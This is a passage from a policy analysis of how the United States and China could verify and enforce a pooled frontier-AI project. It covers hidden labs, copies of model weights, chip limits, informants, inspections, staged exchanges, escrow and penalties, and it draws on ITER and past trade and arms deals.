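*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research, with a separate group for covert projects. One approach, found in several proposals for AI agreements, is to monitor where researchers work. The Verifier would begin with people who could lead a frontier training run, probably a few hundred in each country. She would track their publications, conference visits and employers, starting before the talks began, and ask about anyone who disappeared from view.

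When researchers stop publishing, they may have moved to a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, but the same inference would be weaker now because frontier labs publish little about their best work. A researcher who stops publishing may also have founded a company, fallen ill or signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

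Researchers would be easier to follow in the United States, where many post their jobs online and change employers in public. But a researcher who moves to a classified programme can lawfully refuse to describe her work, and a private company may employ her as cover. In China, the state can reassign researchers and tell their former colleagues to say nothing. The travel list described earlier could help, since a person who still needed permission to go abroad but had no visible job would be worth asking about.

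The partners could also look for a hidden team's results. If one state's companies or hackers began doing things that the joint model could not, the other state would have good reason to ask how. But this evidence would come late, and there would be none if the team saved its model for a crisis.

### Copies of contributed weights

No one can establish that a state has kept no copy of a model's weights. Inspectors can watch it erase a drive, but it may have made another copy the night before at almost no cost. A promise to keep no copies would mainly burden the state that honoured it, so the partners should leave it out and concentrate on the chips needed to run a copy.

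*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a limit for a different purpose, which is to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The proposed treaty would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of working memory, so 16 of them hold 1,280 gigabytes, too little for the two-terabyte, trillion-parameter model described earlier. If the state compressed the model to one byte per parameter, it would need 1,000 gigabytes and fit with room to spare. A 16-chip limit would stop a state from running such a model at full precision at one unmonitored site, but the state could still run a compressed copy for a small group of users.

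The limit would do more to prevent further training. Sixteen chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about six months to perform 10^23 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow for post-training. But a smaller change, such as removing a model's refusals to help with cyberattacks, takes far less compute and could be finished in days.

Such a limit would work only if the Verifier could find the chips. If a state had 100,000 undeclared chips, it could run thousands of copies of the model whatever the agreement allowed. In a joint project, each partner would also have its own declared chips for running the model, and could load an altered version onto them unless someone checked. A limit on chips also would not stop a state from saving a copy and running it after leaving the project, when it could use every chip in the country.

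A copy found outside the project would not prove that the contributing state had kept it, because a third country might have stolen it from either partner. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found American labs could not protect their weights against theft by a state. The project could make small, harmless changes to each partner's copy so that investigators could tell which one had leaked, though a thief might remove these marks by training the model further.

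### Informants, challenge inspections and intelligence

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, since they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

The formula for finding an empty rack also gives the chance that at least one insider reports a breach, if insiders decide independently. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting in a given year, a hidden project with 500 people would have a 92 per cent chance of producing a report that year, but one with 50 people would have only a 22 per cent chance. If fear made each person ten times less likely to speak, the chance for the 500-person project would also fall to 22 per cent. These rates are invented, and real insiders influence one another, but the formula shows why small, AI-assisted teams would weaken whistleblower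 programmes everywhere, and why those programmes would be weakest in a party-state.

An informant in China would take an enormous risk. Chinese courts can impose the death penalty for espionage, and former American officials have said that China killed or imprisoned around 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Vladimir Pasechnik, the Soviet germ-weapons scientist, defected while in France, and travel curbs on AI researchers and their families would make such an escape harder. A programme for Chinese informants would have to offer asylum to whole families. Even then, the Verifier should expect few reports and should not treat their absence as reassurance.

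An American engineer faces less danger and can easily find a journalist or lawyer. If a private lab kept a model back to protect its profits, someone would probably talk. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it was not written for someone who tells a Chinese inspector about a hidden model. If the programme were classified, the engineer could go to prison. Democracies have punished such disclosures severely. Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, for 18 years after he described its nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986.

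A democracy can also keep a very large secret. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and Harry Truman learned its full purpose only after he became president. Soviet intelligence knew much more, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies worked inside the project. China would therefore learn little about a classified American lab by watching American companies. It would have to rely on its own spies or on a law that let cleared staff report breaches to the joint inspectorate without committing a crime.

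Challenge inspections would be most useful against hidden compute. A state can delete a model in seconds, but it would struggle to remove 10,000 chips and their cooling plant in the two days before inspectors arrive. But the Verifier has to know where to send the inspectors, and a request based on a tip may expose the person who gave it. Each partner could have a fixed number of challenges a year, say 12, to use without giving a reason. The Verifier could then send inspectors to several sites it does not suspect along with the one it does. This would protect informants and make each request less of an accusation.

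In the United States, an unexplained challenge would need a law that treated it as a routine inspection, and the courts might not accept such a law. Chinese officials would be more likely to declare the building a military site, as North Korea did, so each state should have to list its closed sites at the start.

National intelligence agencies can investigate without the other side's consent. Harack and colleagues think agencies can learn roughly what a rival is doing, such as how much it invests in chips and power, but can't reliably learn what the chips are computing. The agencies' evidence is hard to share, and Baker and colleagues note that third parties struggle to verify it. Agencies can also be wrong. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented an account of mobile germ-weapons laboratories that the United States used to justify its 2003 invasion of Iraq.

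The IAEA reduces that risk by comparing the state's reports, inspectors' findings and information from other sources. Krawec describes the database its analysts use for public sources, which collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day. She rates a similar database for AI as highly feasible, since researchers could build it without any government's permission. It would cover American labs better than Chinese ones and would include almost no classified work.

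A pooling agreement should also forbid each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them, as the 1972 American-Soviet missile treaty did. Both governments would expect spies in their labs, though neither would agree to tolerate them.

### What a clean search is worth

The Verifier can use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to decide how much a search that finds nothing should reassure her. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has a hidden lab. She runs a search that would find such a lab half the time, and it finds nothing. For now, assume the search never raises a false alarm.

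Imagine 100 states in this position. Thirty have a hidden lab, and the search finds 15 of them. Of the 85 states with a clean result, 15 still have a hidden lab, which is about 18 per cent. In general, if *p* is the chance before the search and *d* is the detection rate,

chance of a hidden lab after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

| Detection rate | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 60% |
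|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 28% | 57% |
| 25% | 8% | 24% | 53% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 43% |
| 80% | 2% | 8% | 23% |
| 95% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

If a weak search finds nothing, the suspicion that a state is hiding a lab should fall very little. To bring a 30 per cent suspicion down to 5 per cent, the Verifier would need a detection rate of about 88 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, she would need almost 98 per cent. Nobody knows the detection rate for hidden AI labs. Epoch AI's range for chip smuggling, a different activity, is 10 to 80 per cent. If the same range applied to labs, a search that found nothing would lower the 30 per cent suspicion to somewhere between 8 and 28 per cent.

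Repeated searches help if they fail for different reasons. If a second search with a 50 per cent detection rate also found nothing, the chance that something was held back would fall from 18 to about 10 per cent, and a third such search would reduce it to about 5. But if all three relied on satellite images, they would probably all miss the same small site, and the chance would stay close to 18 per cent. The Verifier would learn more by following satellite images with a check of chip purchases and then a programme for informants.

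The detection rate also depends on what the state is hiding. The same search might find a 100,000-chip data centre 90 per cent of the time, a 1,000-chip site 20 per cent of the time and a spare copy of the weights almost never. The Verifier should therefore calculate a separate detection rate for each. Otherwise, when a search finds nothing, two governments could disagree about what it has ruled out.

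Suppose the search also wrongly reports a hidden lab in 10 per cent of the states that have none. Of the 100 states, it would correctly accuse 15 and wrongly accuse 7, so only about 68 per cent of its accusations would be right. That is ample reason to send inspectors, but it does not justify expelling a partner from the project.

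## Making sure the contribution arrives

A state can declare its lab accurately and completely and still fail to contribute it to the project. The record of the United States and China is more mixed than the usual worry suggests, which is that a democracy will default because so many people can block its pledge, while a party-state will deliver because its leader only has to give the order.

### From signature to handover

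An American president could sign a pooling agreement quickly, but delivering the contribution would require further steps. The table lists those steps and the documents that would prove to a partner that each had been completed.

| Step | Proof | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Congress approves the agreement | A Senate resolution passed by two-thirds, or an act of both houses | A later president withdraws |
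| Congress gives the government the powers it needs | A published statute | A court strikes part of it down |
| Congress provides the money | An appropriations act, usually every year, and Treasury records of payment | A later Congress votes less, or the president withholds the money |
| The lab consents, or the government compels it | A board resolution, any shareholder vote and a signed contract; or a seizure order that has survived appeal | The lab breaks the contract and pays damages |
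| Title passes to the project | An updated share register, signed transfers of patents and leases, and export licences | A cloud company refuses to transfer its lease |
| Staff join | Contracts between each researcher and the project | Researchers resign |
| The project accepts the contribution | A certificate that both partners' inspectors sign after testing | The next instalment doesn't come |

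A partner could easily mistake one of these documents for another. A statute that authorises a contribution doesn't fund it, and even an appropriation may not be enough. In August 2025 President Trump held back $4.9 billion of foreign aid that Congress had approved, by asking Congress to cancel it so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress acted. Company consent may also involve more people than the chief executive. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say when it restructured in 2025. They would probably want a say again if it joined a project with China.

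In September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise to the president that would not satisfy any line of the table. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text is not a law and names no common auditor or testing method.

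The accord shows that a president can quickly get the heads of the labs to sign something. But if it had pledged their labs to a joint project, no court could have enforced the pledge. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, and their companies own much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. A partner should treat a document like this as a sign that the companies are willing to negotiate.

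The Chinese process would be shorter. The leadership would decide, a ministry would instruct the lab, and the lab would sign whatever contracts the project required. But the decision and the instruction could be secret, so a partner might have no reliable evidence of progress until the contribution began to arrive. The American process could fail at more points, but most failures would be public. If a House committee left the project out of its spending bill, Beijing could read about it months before the money ran out.

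### Pledges to the ITER fusion reactor

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a useful test because the United States, China, Russia and the European Union all promised to supply parts of it. The agreement took effect in October 2007 and runs for 35 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). The European Union, as host, bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost, and the United States, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea bear about 9 per cent each.

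Components make up more than 80 per cent of ITER's estimated cost, and members also pay cash for the ITER Organization's staff and for assembling the machine. Each member has a domestic agency that pays companies, mostly from that member, to build the parts the member owes. The agency and the ITER Organization first sign a procurement arrangement that specifies the part and its agreed value. The member earns that value as credit when the organisation accepts the work, whatever the part actually cost, so it bears any overrun and keeps any saving. Crediting work at an agreed value would suit a pool of AI labs, because Chinese and American engineers may be paid very differently for the same work.

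The first American default came within months. Congress had authorised participation in 2005, and the Bush administration requested $160 million for fiscal 2008. In December 2007 Congress removed nearly all of it in last-minute cuts to bring total federal spending down to the level the president demanded, as Physics Today's *Increased funding for physical sciences evaporates after budget showdown* describes. The final act gave "$0 for the U.S. contribution to ITER" and $10.7 million for related research, according to AIP's *Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default* (2008). World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter* reported that the United States said it would have to suspend its financial participation.

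In April 2008 Senator Lamar Alexander warned that the United States might owe $750 million under the agreement's default clause. A supplementary bill later added $15.5 million to keep the American team together. For 2009 the president requested $214 million, and negotiators from the two houses settled on $124 million, according to *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009).

The United States fell short again a decade later. It made no cash payment for fiscal 2016 or 2017 and owed $65 million, according to Physics Today's *Scientific panel urges US to stay in ITER* (2018). Its supply of components was also about $50 million short in 2017. The Department of Energy had estimated that it would need $275 million for 2018, but Congress provided $122 million. Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* adds that Alexander, who had warned of the default in 2008, tried with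 Senator Dianne Feinstein to end the funding in three bills. House negotiators restored it each time.

The United States has nevertheless stayed in ITER. By 2023 it had contributed more than $2.9 billion, adjusted for inflation, and Congress provided $240 million for fiscal 2024. Its manufacturing record is better than its payment record. DOE's *US Participation in the ITER Project* (2016) stated that American components had met the key milestones and raised concerns that other members would fall behind.

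The authoritarian states have been the steadier contributors to ITER. An ITER spokesman told Physics Today in 2018 that China and the other members with equal shares were "pulling their weight". He worked for all the members and had reason to be polite, but he was willing to criticise the Americans. Russia has kept supplying magnets and heating equipment since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման նախագծում* (2026) explains that ITER's rules don't allow members to expel one another.

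Other members can't easily make up for a missing contribution. Bernard Bigot, then ITER's director-general, testified that one member's shortfall could have "a cascading effect" on every other member, according to the ITER Organization's *US Congressional hearing*. Moving production of an American part to another country wasn't practical, because a new manufacturer could need years to qualify. A joint AI project should therefore avoid relying on one state for anything essential, such as the only team that understands its training software.

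Most of ITER's delay has had little to do with unpaid money. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports that experiments will now begin in 2034, about 18 years later than first planned. After leak tests in late 2021, engineers found cracks in the cooling pipes of a heat shield. They decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and had to lift out a section of the reactor they had already installed. Since a contribution can arrive and still be useless, an AI project should give full credit for a cluster only once it has worked for, say, three months.

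### Five yearly approvals

Congress would face the same decision every year if it funded a joint AI project as it funds ITER. Suppose the project needs five yearly approvals and each has a 90 per cent chance of passing. If the votes are independent, the chance that all five pass is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

The American contribution would therefore have a 41 per cent chance of at least one interruption, even though each vote looked likely to pass. For a 90 per cent chance of five years without interruption, each approval would need a 98 per cent chance of passing.

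The five votes are more likely to all pass than this calculation implies, because they aren't independent. Once Congress has funded a project, the project has a constituency that makes later votes more likely to go the same way. An interruption in funding also need not end the project, as ITER shows. But a year without money would harm an AI lab more than a fusion reactor, because the lab's models would be out of date when funding resumed.

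Congress can reduce the number of funding votes by providing several years' money in advance, as it did for semiconductor factories in the CHIPS Act of 2022. If a single vote has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the partner has roughly a 90 per cent chance of being paid, unless a later Congress cancels the remaining money. Advance funding would be one of the most useful things a partner could ask for.

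The same calculation applies to a party-state. If there is a 90 per cent chance each year that the Chinese leadership still considers the pledge worth keeping, the chance that it does so five years running is again 59 per cent. China holds no public vote, so its partner would find the yearly chance much harder to estimate.

### China's purchases under the Phase One trade deal

In the Phase One trade deal, signed with the first Trump administration in January 2020, China promised to increase its purchases of American goods and services by a combined $200 billion over 2020 and 2021, compared with 2017 levels. These purchases could be checked without sending inspectors to China. In *Here's How Much China Has Bought From the U.S*, Chad Bown (2020), an economist then at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, compared Chinese import records and American export records with the deal's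 annual targets, which he divided up by month.

By his final count, reported in The Cattle Range's *China bought none of the $200 billion it promised from the U.S* (2022), China bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion of American exports it had committed to buy. That was 57 per cent of the commitment, and less than China would have bought if it had continued at its 2017 rate, according to FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal*. The US trade representative's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) puts the commitment higher, at more than $535 billion, and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, which would mean that China bought about 59 per cent.

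The shortfall is weak evidence that Beijing never meant to keep its word. Fox Business' *China stiffed US on Trump Phase 1 trade agreement* reports that Bown named the pandemic and the trade war as major causes. For example, Chinese tourists' spending counted toward the services target, and they stopped travelling within weeks of the signing. But the shortfall does suggest that a party-state can't always deliver what it promises. Many of the purchases depended on what Chinese firms and households wanted to buy, which Beijing couldn't fully control.

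Beijing has done better at meeting its pledges when it could use state companies. The White House announced in November 2025 that China had agreed to buy at least 12 million tons of American soybeans by the end of the year. The deadline later moved to February. Gu and Cang, citing traders, reported in *China's soy purchases hit 12 million tons to meet US pledge* that China had booked the full amount by January. Sinograin, the state company that manages China's reserves, bought a large part of it.

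China has since made further deliveries conditional. It had also promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year through 2028. *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from November that China was unlikely to meet this pledge in 2026. Beijing said more purchases depended on tariff cuts the two sides had agreed in September, which were still pending. Because China's leadership can order deliveries, it can also withhold later ones until it gets something it wants.

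The United States and China together account for 45 per cent of the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget, and The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. Across these cases, whether a government delivers seems to depend more on what it promised than on its type of government. China has been reliable when its own agencies controlled the whole task, as with reactor parts and soybeans, and much less so when it needed millions of buyers to cooperate. The United States has been unreliable when it needed a new vote each year.

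For China, contributing a lab would be more like contributing the reactor parts, since Beijing can direct the lab. The United States would need both the yearly votes and a private company's agreement.

### What research on alliances has found

Political scientists have tested whether democracies keep their promises mainly by studying military alliances, which are numerous and have written terms. In 1996 Kurt Taylor Gaubatz compared how long alliances had lasted since the early nineteenth century. Alliances between two democracies lasted longer than those between two non-democracies or mixed pairs. This is only modestly encouraging for a Chinese-American project, which would be a mixed pair. Duration also doesn't prove that allies would keep their promises, since an alliance can last for decades because nothing tests it.

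Brett Ashley Leeds dealt with that problem in 2003 by studying alliances tested by war between 1816 and 1944 and recording whether each state did what its treaty required. Non-democracies were more likely to break their commitments, and so were major powers, which suffer less from a bad reputation. Her results suggest that the American pledge is the more reliable one because the United States is a democracy, though both pledges come from major powers and are less reliable for that reason.

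In 2009 Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied how changes of leader affected alliances from 1919 to 1989. In non-democracies, new leaders who relied on different social groups than their predecessors were more likely to end an alliance in breach of its terms than those who relied on the same groups. In democracies such a change in support made little difference, which they explain by arguing that democratic institutions make policy harder to reverse.

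Recent American behaviour fits that explanation better than it may seem to. Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and has twice withdrawn it from the Paris climate agreement. Congress had not approved either agreement, so no institution blocked him. This gives a partner another reason to insist on a statute.

In 2004 Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch disputed the view that democracies are more reliable. They argued that voters' shifting majorities make democratic policy unstable, and found that democratic allies were less likely to intervene when their partners were at war. They disagree with Leeds partly because they counted whether allies intervened, while Leeds checked what each treaty required. An ally can stay out of a war without breaking a treaty that never required it to fight.

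Jessica Weeks studied threats rather than treaties. A threat is more believable if the leader who makes it would be punished at home for backing down. Many scholars had assumed that only voters could inflict that punishment. In 2008 Weeks compared how often states resisted threats from democracies and from different types of autocracy in military disputes after the Second World War. Threats from one-party states and most other autocracies worked about as well as those from democracies, though personal dictatorships were among the exceptions. She argued that senior party figures can make a leader's threats believable, as voters do, if they can coordinate to punish the leader and other states can see that they might.

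China has usually counted as a one-party state. But Xi Jinping had presidential term limits abolished in 2018 and has removed many senior officials, so his colleagues may be less able to hold him to a promise than Weeks' category implies.

None of these studies covers handing over technology, and most of their cases predate 1990. They give slight support to the view that democracies keep their commitments more reliably than party-states do. The differences are too small to predict what two particular governments will do over five years, so a pooling agreement should limit the damage if either one stops contributing.

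### Exchange in stages

Suppose each state's contribution is worth *V*, and both divide it into *k* equal stages. Neither begins a new stage until inspectors have confirmed that the other completed the last one. A state that stops delivering can then keep only what its partner has handed over in the current stage, so the partner loses about

*V* ÷ *k*

If two states each pledge 100,000 H100s, worth about $3 billion, and exchange them in ten stages, each state contributes 10,000 chips worth about $300 million per stage. If the chips stay in their owner's data centre, a stage would transfer the right to use them, and the partner would lose the value of that use.

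More stages mean smaller losses, but also more inspections and a later start. If the chance of a default is *q* and each stage costs *c* in inspections and delay, the expected cost is

*qV* ÷ *k* + *kc*

The cost is lowest when *k* is close to the square root of *qV* ÷ *c*. The table uses two invented figures, a 30 per cent chance of default and a cost of $10 million per stage.

| Stages | Expected loss from default | Cost of the stages | Total |
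|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 million | $10 million | $910 million |
| 3 | $300 million | $30 million | $330 million |
| 10 | $90 million | $100 million | $190 million |
| 30 | $30 million | $300 million | $330 million |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few stages. Because pledged models age so quickly, the partners would probably want fewer than ten.

Stages also give each side a reason to keep contributing, because a state that stops loses everything it was still due to receive. That reason is weakest at the end, when little is left to receive. A state that has received nine-tenths of its partner's chips loses little by withholding its own last tenth, and a partner who expects this may stop at the ninth stage or earlier. The partners can make the last stages smaller, or make sure there is always something still to come, such as the next joint model.

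The United States and North Korea tried a staged exchange in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and an American-led consortium agreed to supply fuel oil and build two power reactors. The consortium would not deliver the key nuclear components until inspectors were satisfied with North Korea's declaration. Oil shipments often ran late because Congress was slow to provide the money. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea had already used the oil it received, but it never got a working reactor. Staging the exchange limited the consortium's losses but did not stop the secret programme.

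### Why weights and know-how are harder to protect

Contributing in stages works well for money and chips because each part is useful on its own and the giver can stop supplying more. If the United States halts after four stages, China can use 40,000 chips but not the other 60,000. An owner can also end the use of chips on its own territory.

A model's weights can't be divided in this way. A tenth of the file is worthless and nine-tenths is nearly worthless, so the partner receives almost all the value with the last piece. The giver then loses its lead over the partner and can't get it back.

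The partners could exchange their models in stages, first handing over those finished a year earlier, then those six months old, and finally their current ones. If a partner defaulted in the first stage, the others would lose little, because handing over an old model gives up little of a state's lead. The last stage would still carry the greatest risk, and the leading state, currently the United States, would have the most to lose.

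Know-how is even harder to contribute in stages. An American researcher who has explained a training method to Chinese colleagues can't take the explanation back. Methods also vary widely in value, and one might save a year of work while the next fifty save almost none. The partners can't divide know-how into equal parts when neither knows in advance what the other's secrets are worth.

It therefore makes sense to exchange money and chips first, then older weights, and current weights and the most valuable methods last. At each stage, both states should give the same kind of thing as far as possible. If one gave chips while the other gave methods, only the state giving chips could recover most of its position by stopping its contributions.

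### Escrow and a neutral data centre

Under escrow, a third party holds what each side owes and releases it only when both have done their part. Hostile governments have used it before. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an Algerian account at the Bank of England. The bank released the money when Algeria confirmed that the American hostages had left Tehran, so neither government had to act first and trust the other to follow.

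The same arrangement would suit money for a joint AI project. If Congress paid three years' contributions in advance into an account in a third country, later votes would matter much less.

Escrow can also settle who hands over weights first. Each state would deposit an encrypted copy at a neutral site, where inspectors from both sides would test whether it is the declared model. If both models passed, the site would release the two keys at the same time, after which escrow would give no further protection.

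A stronger arrangement would keep the weights at the neutral site permanently. Both states would send questions there and receive answers, but neither would hold a readable copy, so a state that defaulted would also lose access to the model. However, both would depend on the site's host and on an outside connection in a crisis, which armed forces would be especially unwilling to accept. Goldstein and Salib's plan avoids this dependence by giving each country its own copy.

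The project could also put pledged chips in a data centre in a neutral country. An order from Beijing or a new American law could not reach them there, though replacements might still need American export licences. A large site would take years to build, and the host would need several hundred megawatts of spare power. The host might also come under pressure. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. It suspended the order two months later, after China restricted the company's exports. The partners would be safer with sites in two or three countries.

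The shared kill switches in Forethought's plan are meant to deter the United States from seizing the data centres on its soil once the project has built AGI. Using a kill switch denies the machines to the other side without returning anything to the partner that uses it, so it would deter a seizure but do nothing about a late payment.

### Penalties for late or missing contributions

Penalties in existing organisations tend to be slow or missing. A member of the IAEA can lose its vote once it is more than two years in arrears, by which time an AI project would have replaced its models several times. ITER can't expel a member. The United States could see from monthly data that China was behind on its Phase One purchases, and ABC 17 News' *China misses trade targets it promised to Trump* reports that China was never on track. But the United States didn't open a formal investigation until October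 2025, almost four years after the deadline.

Governments hesitate to use very severe penalties. Forethought's plan would cut off AI-related trade with countries that won't stop training their own frontier models. Few governments would do that to a partner for delivering chips six weeks late.

A proportional rule would be easier to apply. If a state delivered 80 per cent of the chip-hours it owed in one quarter, it would receive 80 per cent of its share of the project's computing time in the next. It would recover the rest by making up the shortfall. The project's logs would supply the figures, so nobody would have to assign blame.

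Each state could also post a bond. The settlement over the American hostages put $1 billion of Iran's money into a security account to pay American claims, and Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. In the ten-stage exchange of chips, a bond of $300 million would cover the whole loss from a default. No bond could compensate a state for the loss of its lead in AI, so bonds would protect weights and know-how far less well.

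Penalties stop working on a state that has already decided to leave. If it has the model weights and enough chips of its own, it may be willing to lose access to the next model. The strongest protection is then how much the project still has to offer, which depends on both sides continuing to contribute.

### When the evidence is unclear

Inspectors will often find a problem without knowing what caused it. A cluster may deliver 85 per cent of its promised hours because of faulty cooling or because the host is using it at night. The partners need to agree beforehand on what to do while the cause is still uncertain.

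Suppose there is a chance *p* that the shortfall is deliberate. Acting against an innocent partner would cost *C*, and failing to act against a guilty one would cost *L*. It makes sense to act when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If a month's pause costs $30 million and continuing would put another $300 million stage at risk, the partners should pause once the chance of cheating exceeds about 9 per cent. If wrongly expelling a partner would destroy a $3 billion project, they should expel it only once that chance exceeds about 91 per cent. An accusation with a two-in-three chance of being right would therefore justify a pause but not an expulsion. Small stages make it safer to wait, because they limit what a guilty partner can take while the inquiry continues.

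Either side should be able to pause the next stage for 30 days without proving anything. Work on contributions that had already arrived would continue. The suspected state would have to answer a set list of questions and admit inspectors, and refusing would bring the same automatic penalty as any other refusal of access. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation.

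A state might also invent doubts to delay its own deliveries. The agreement could let each side pause deliveries twice a year and make it pay for any pause in which no problem was found. Heavier penalties should require more than one party's consent, as Baker and colleagues recommend for verification tools that can also enforce rules. With only two partners, this requirement would let the accused state block its own punishment, so a neutral member should have the deciding vote.

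## Whether unequal transparency defeats a deal on equal terms

The United States and China could sign a pooling agreement as equals and still disagree about whether it was fair. "Equal" could mean that both states contribute the same amount, that both accept the same inspection rules, or that each ends up equally confident that the other has kept its pledge. The specimen declaration shows how hard it is to define equal contributions. Equal rules and equal confidence are easier to define, but the partners can't have both if outsiders can already see much more of one country than of the other.

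### The same rules or the same confidence

Suppose each government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other has a hidden lab. Journalists, public records and former employees would expose such a lab half the time in the open state, but only 10 per cent of the time in the closed one. The agreement allows 20 inspection visits to each country, which together would find a hidden lab half the time. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that visits and public sources succeed or fail independently. The table gives the suspicion that remains if nobody finds anything.

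| | Public sources would find the lab | Visits would find it | At least one would find it | Suspicion that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open state, 20 visits | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Closed state, 20 visits | 10% | 50% | 55% | 16% |
| Closed state, 37 visits | 10% | 72% | 75% | 10% |

Under identical rules, the open state has more doubt about its partner than its partner has about it. To remove the difference, inspectors would have to visit the closed state almost twice as often. Its government could fairly object that it was accepting 17 extra visits for the same rights in the project.

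The IAEA faced this objection when it began tailoring its inspections to what it knew about each country. In the early 2010s, Russia and several other states complained that the approach could be subjective and discriminatory, and the agency's staff spent about two years answering them.

The partners could reduce the grievance by using the single limit on undetected chips suggested earlier, which lets the number of visits vary with what each state publishes. But they would still have to agree on how many visits public information can replace. They could test this by checking what share of the sites in each baseline declaration outsiders had already found. That share would overstate outsiders' chances of finding secret sites, since nobody was hiding most of the declared ones.

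The open state could also accept more visits than its partner needs for verification. In the 1960s, West Germany and other countries without nuclear weapons complained that IAEA inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. In 1967, President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the same inspections. The United States was openly building bombs, and inspections of civilian plants couldn't have shown whether it was, but they made the burden look fairer.

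### The transparency-security trade-off

Extra visits are a problem for a closed state even if nobody calls them discriminatory. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying, such as where a base is weak. They use this to explain why states keep arming when an agreement could leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they argue that a state could end this fear by allowing inspections.

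In their model, one state can arm in secret while another monitors it. In each period the secret effort costs *k* and succeeds with probability *x*. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability *d*. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, because the state uses its new weapons to demand concessions. In both cases the cheat loses *B*, the benefit of the agreement. *G* is the gain from success, compared with the position of a cheat whom the monitor has caught and punished. Leaving out a small discount for future benefits, the state has no reason to cheat if

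[*x* + *d*(1 − *x*)] × *B* ≥ *xG* − *k*

The left side is the expected loss from exposure, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. If *x* is 0.1, *B* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1, the monitor needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting the effort. Doubling the gain from success raises this minimum to 67 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum the transparency requirement.

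The security requirement sets a maximum level of openness. If inspectors learn too much, their government may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement, so the inspected state won't let them in. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness satisfies both requirements. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

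The model implies that the same visit can harm one state more than another. Inspectors discover few additional secrets in a country with a free press and sites owned by civilian firms, but more in one where the government controls the press and the armed forces own the sites. A closed state therefore gives its partner the most reason to inspect, but it also has the most to lose from inspections.

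Coe and Vaynman test the model on three historical periods. In Iraq, the same security office hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who questioned its staff could have learned how to reach him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had no banned weapons by then, but senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it did.

An open society can have similar fears. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have exposed how few supplies it had. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's consent. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections. One used a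 sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

These cases fit the model well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and they judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials believed. Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can cite security as their objection. The Soviet leadership eventually decided that its generals resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

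### What changes when partners share their labs

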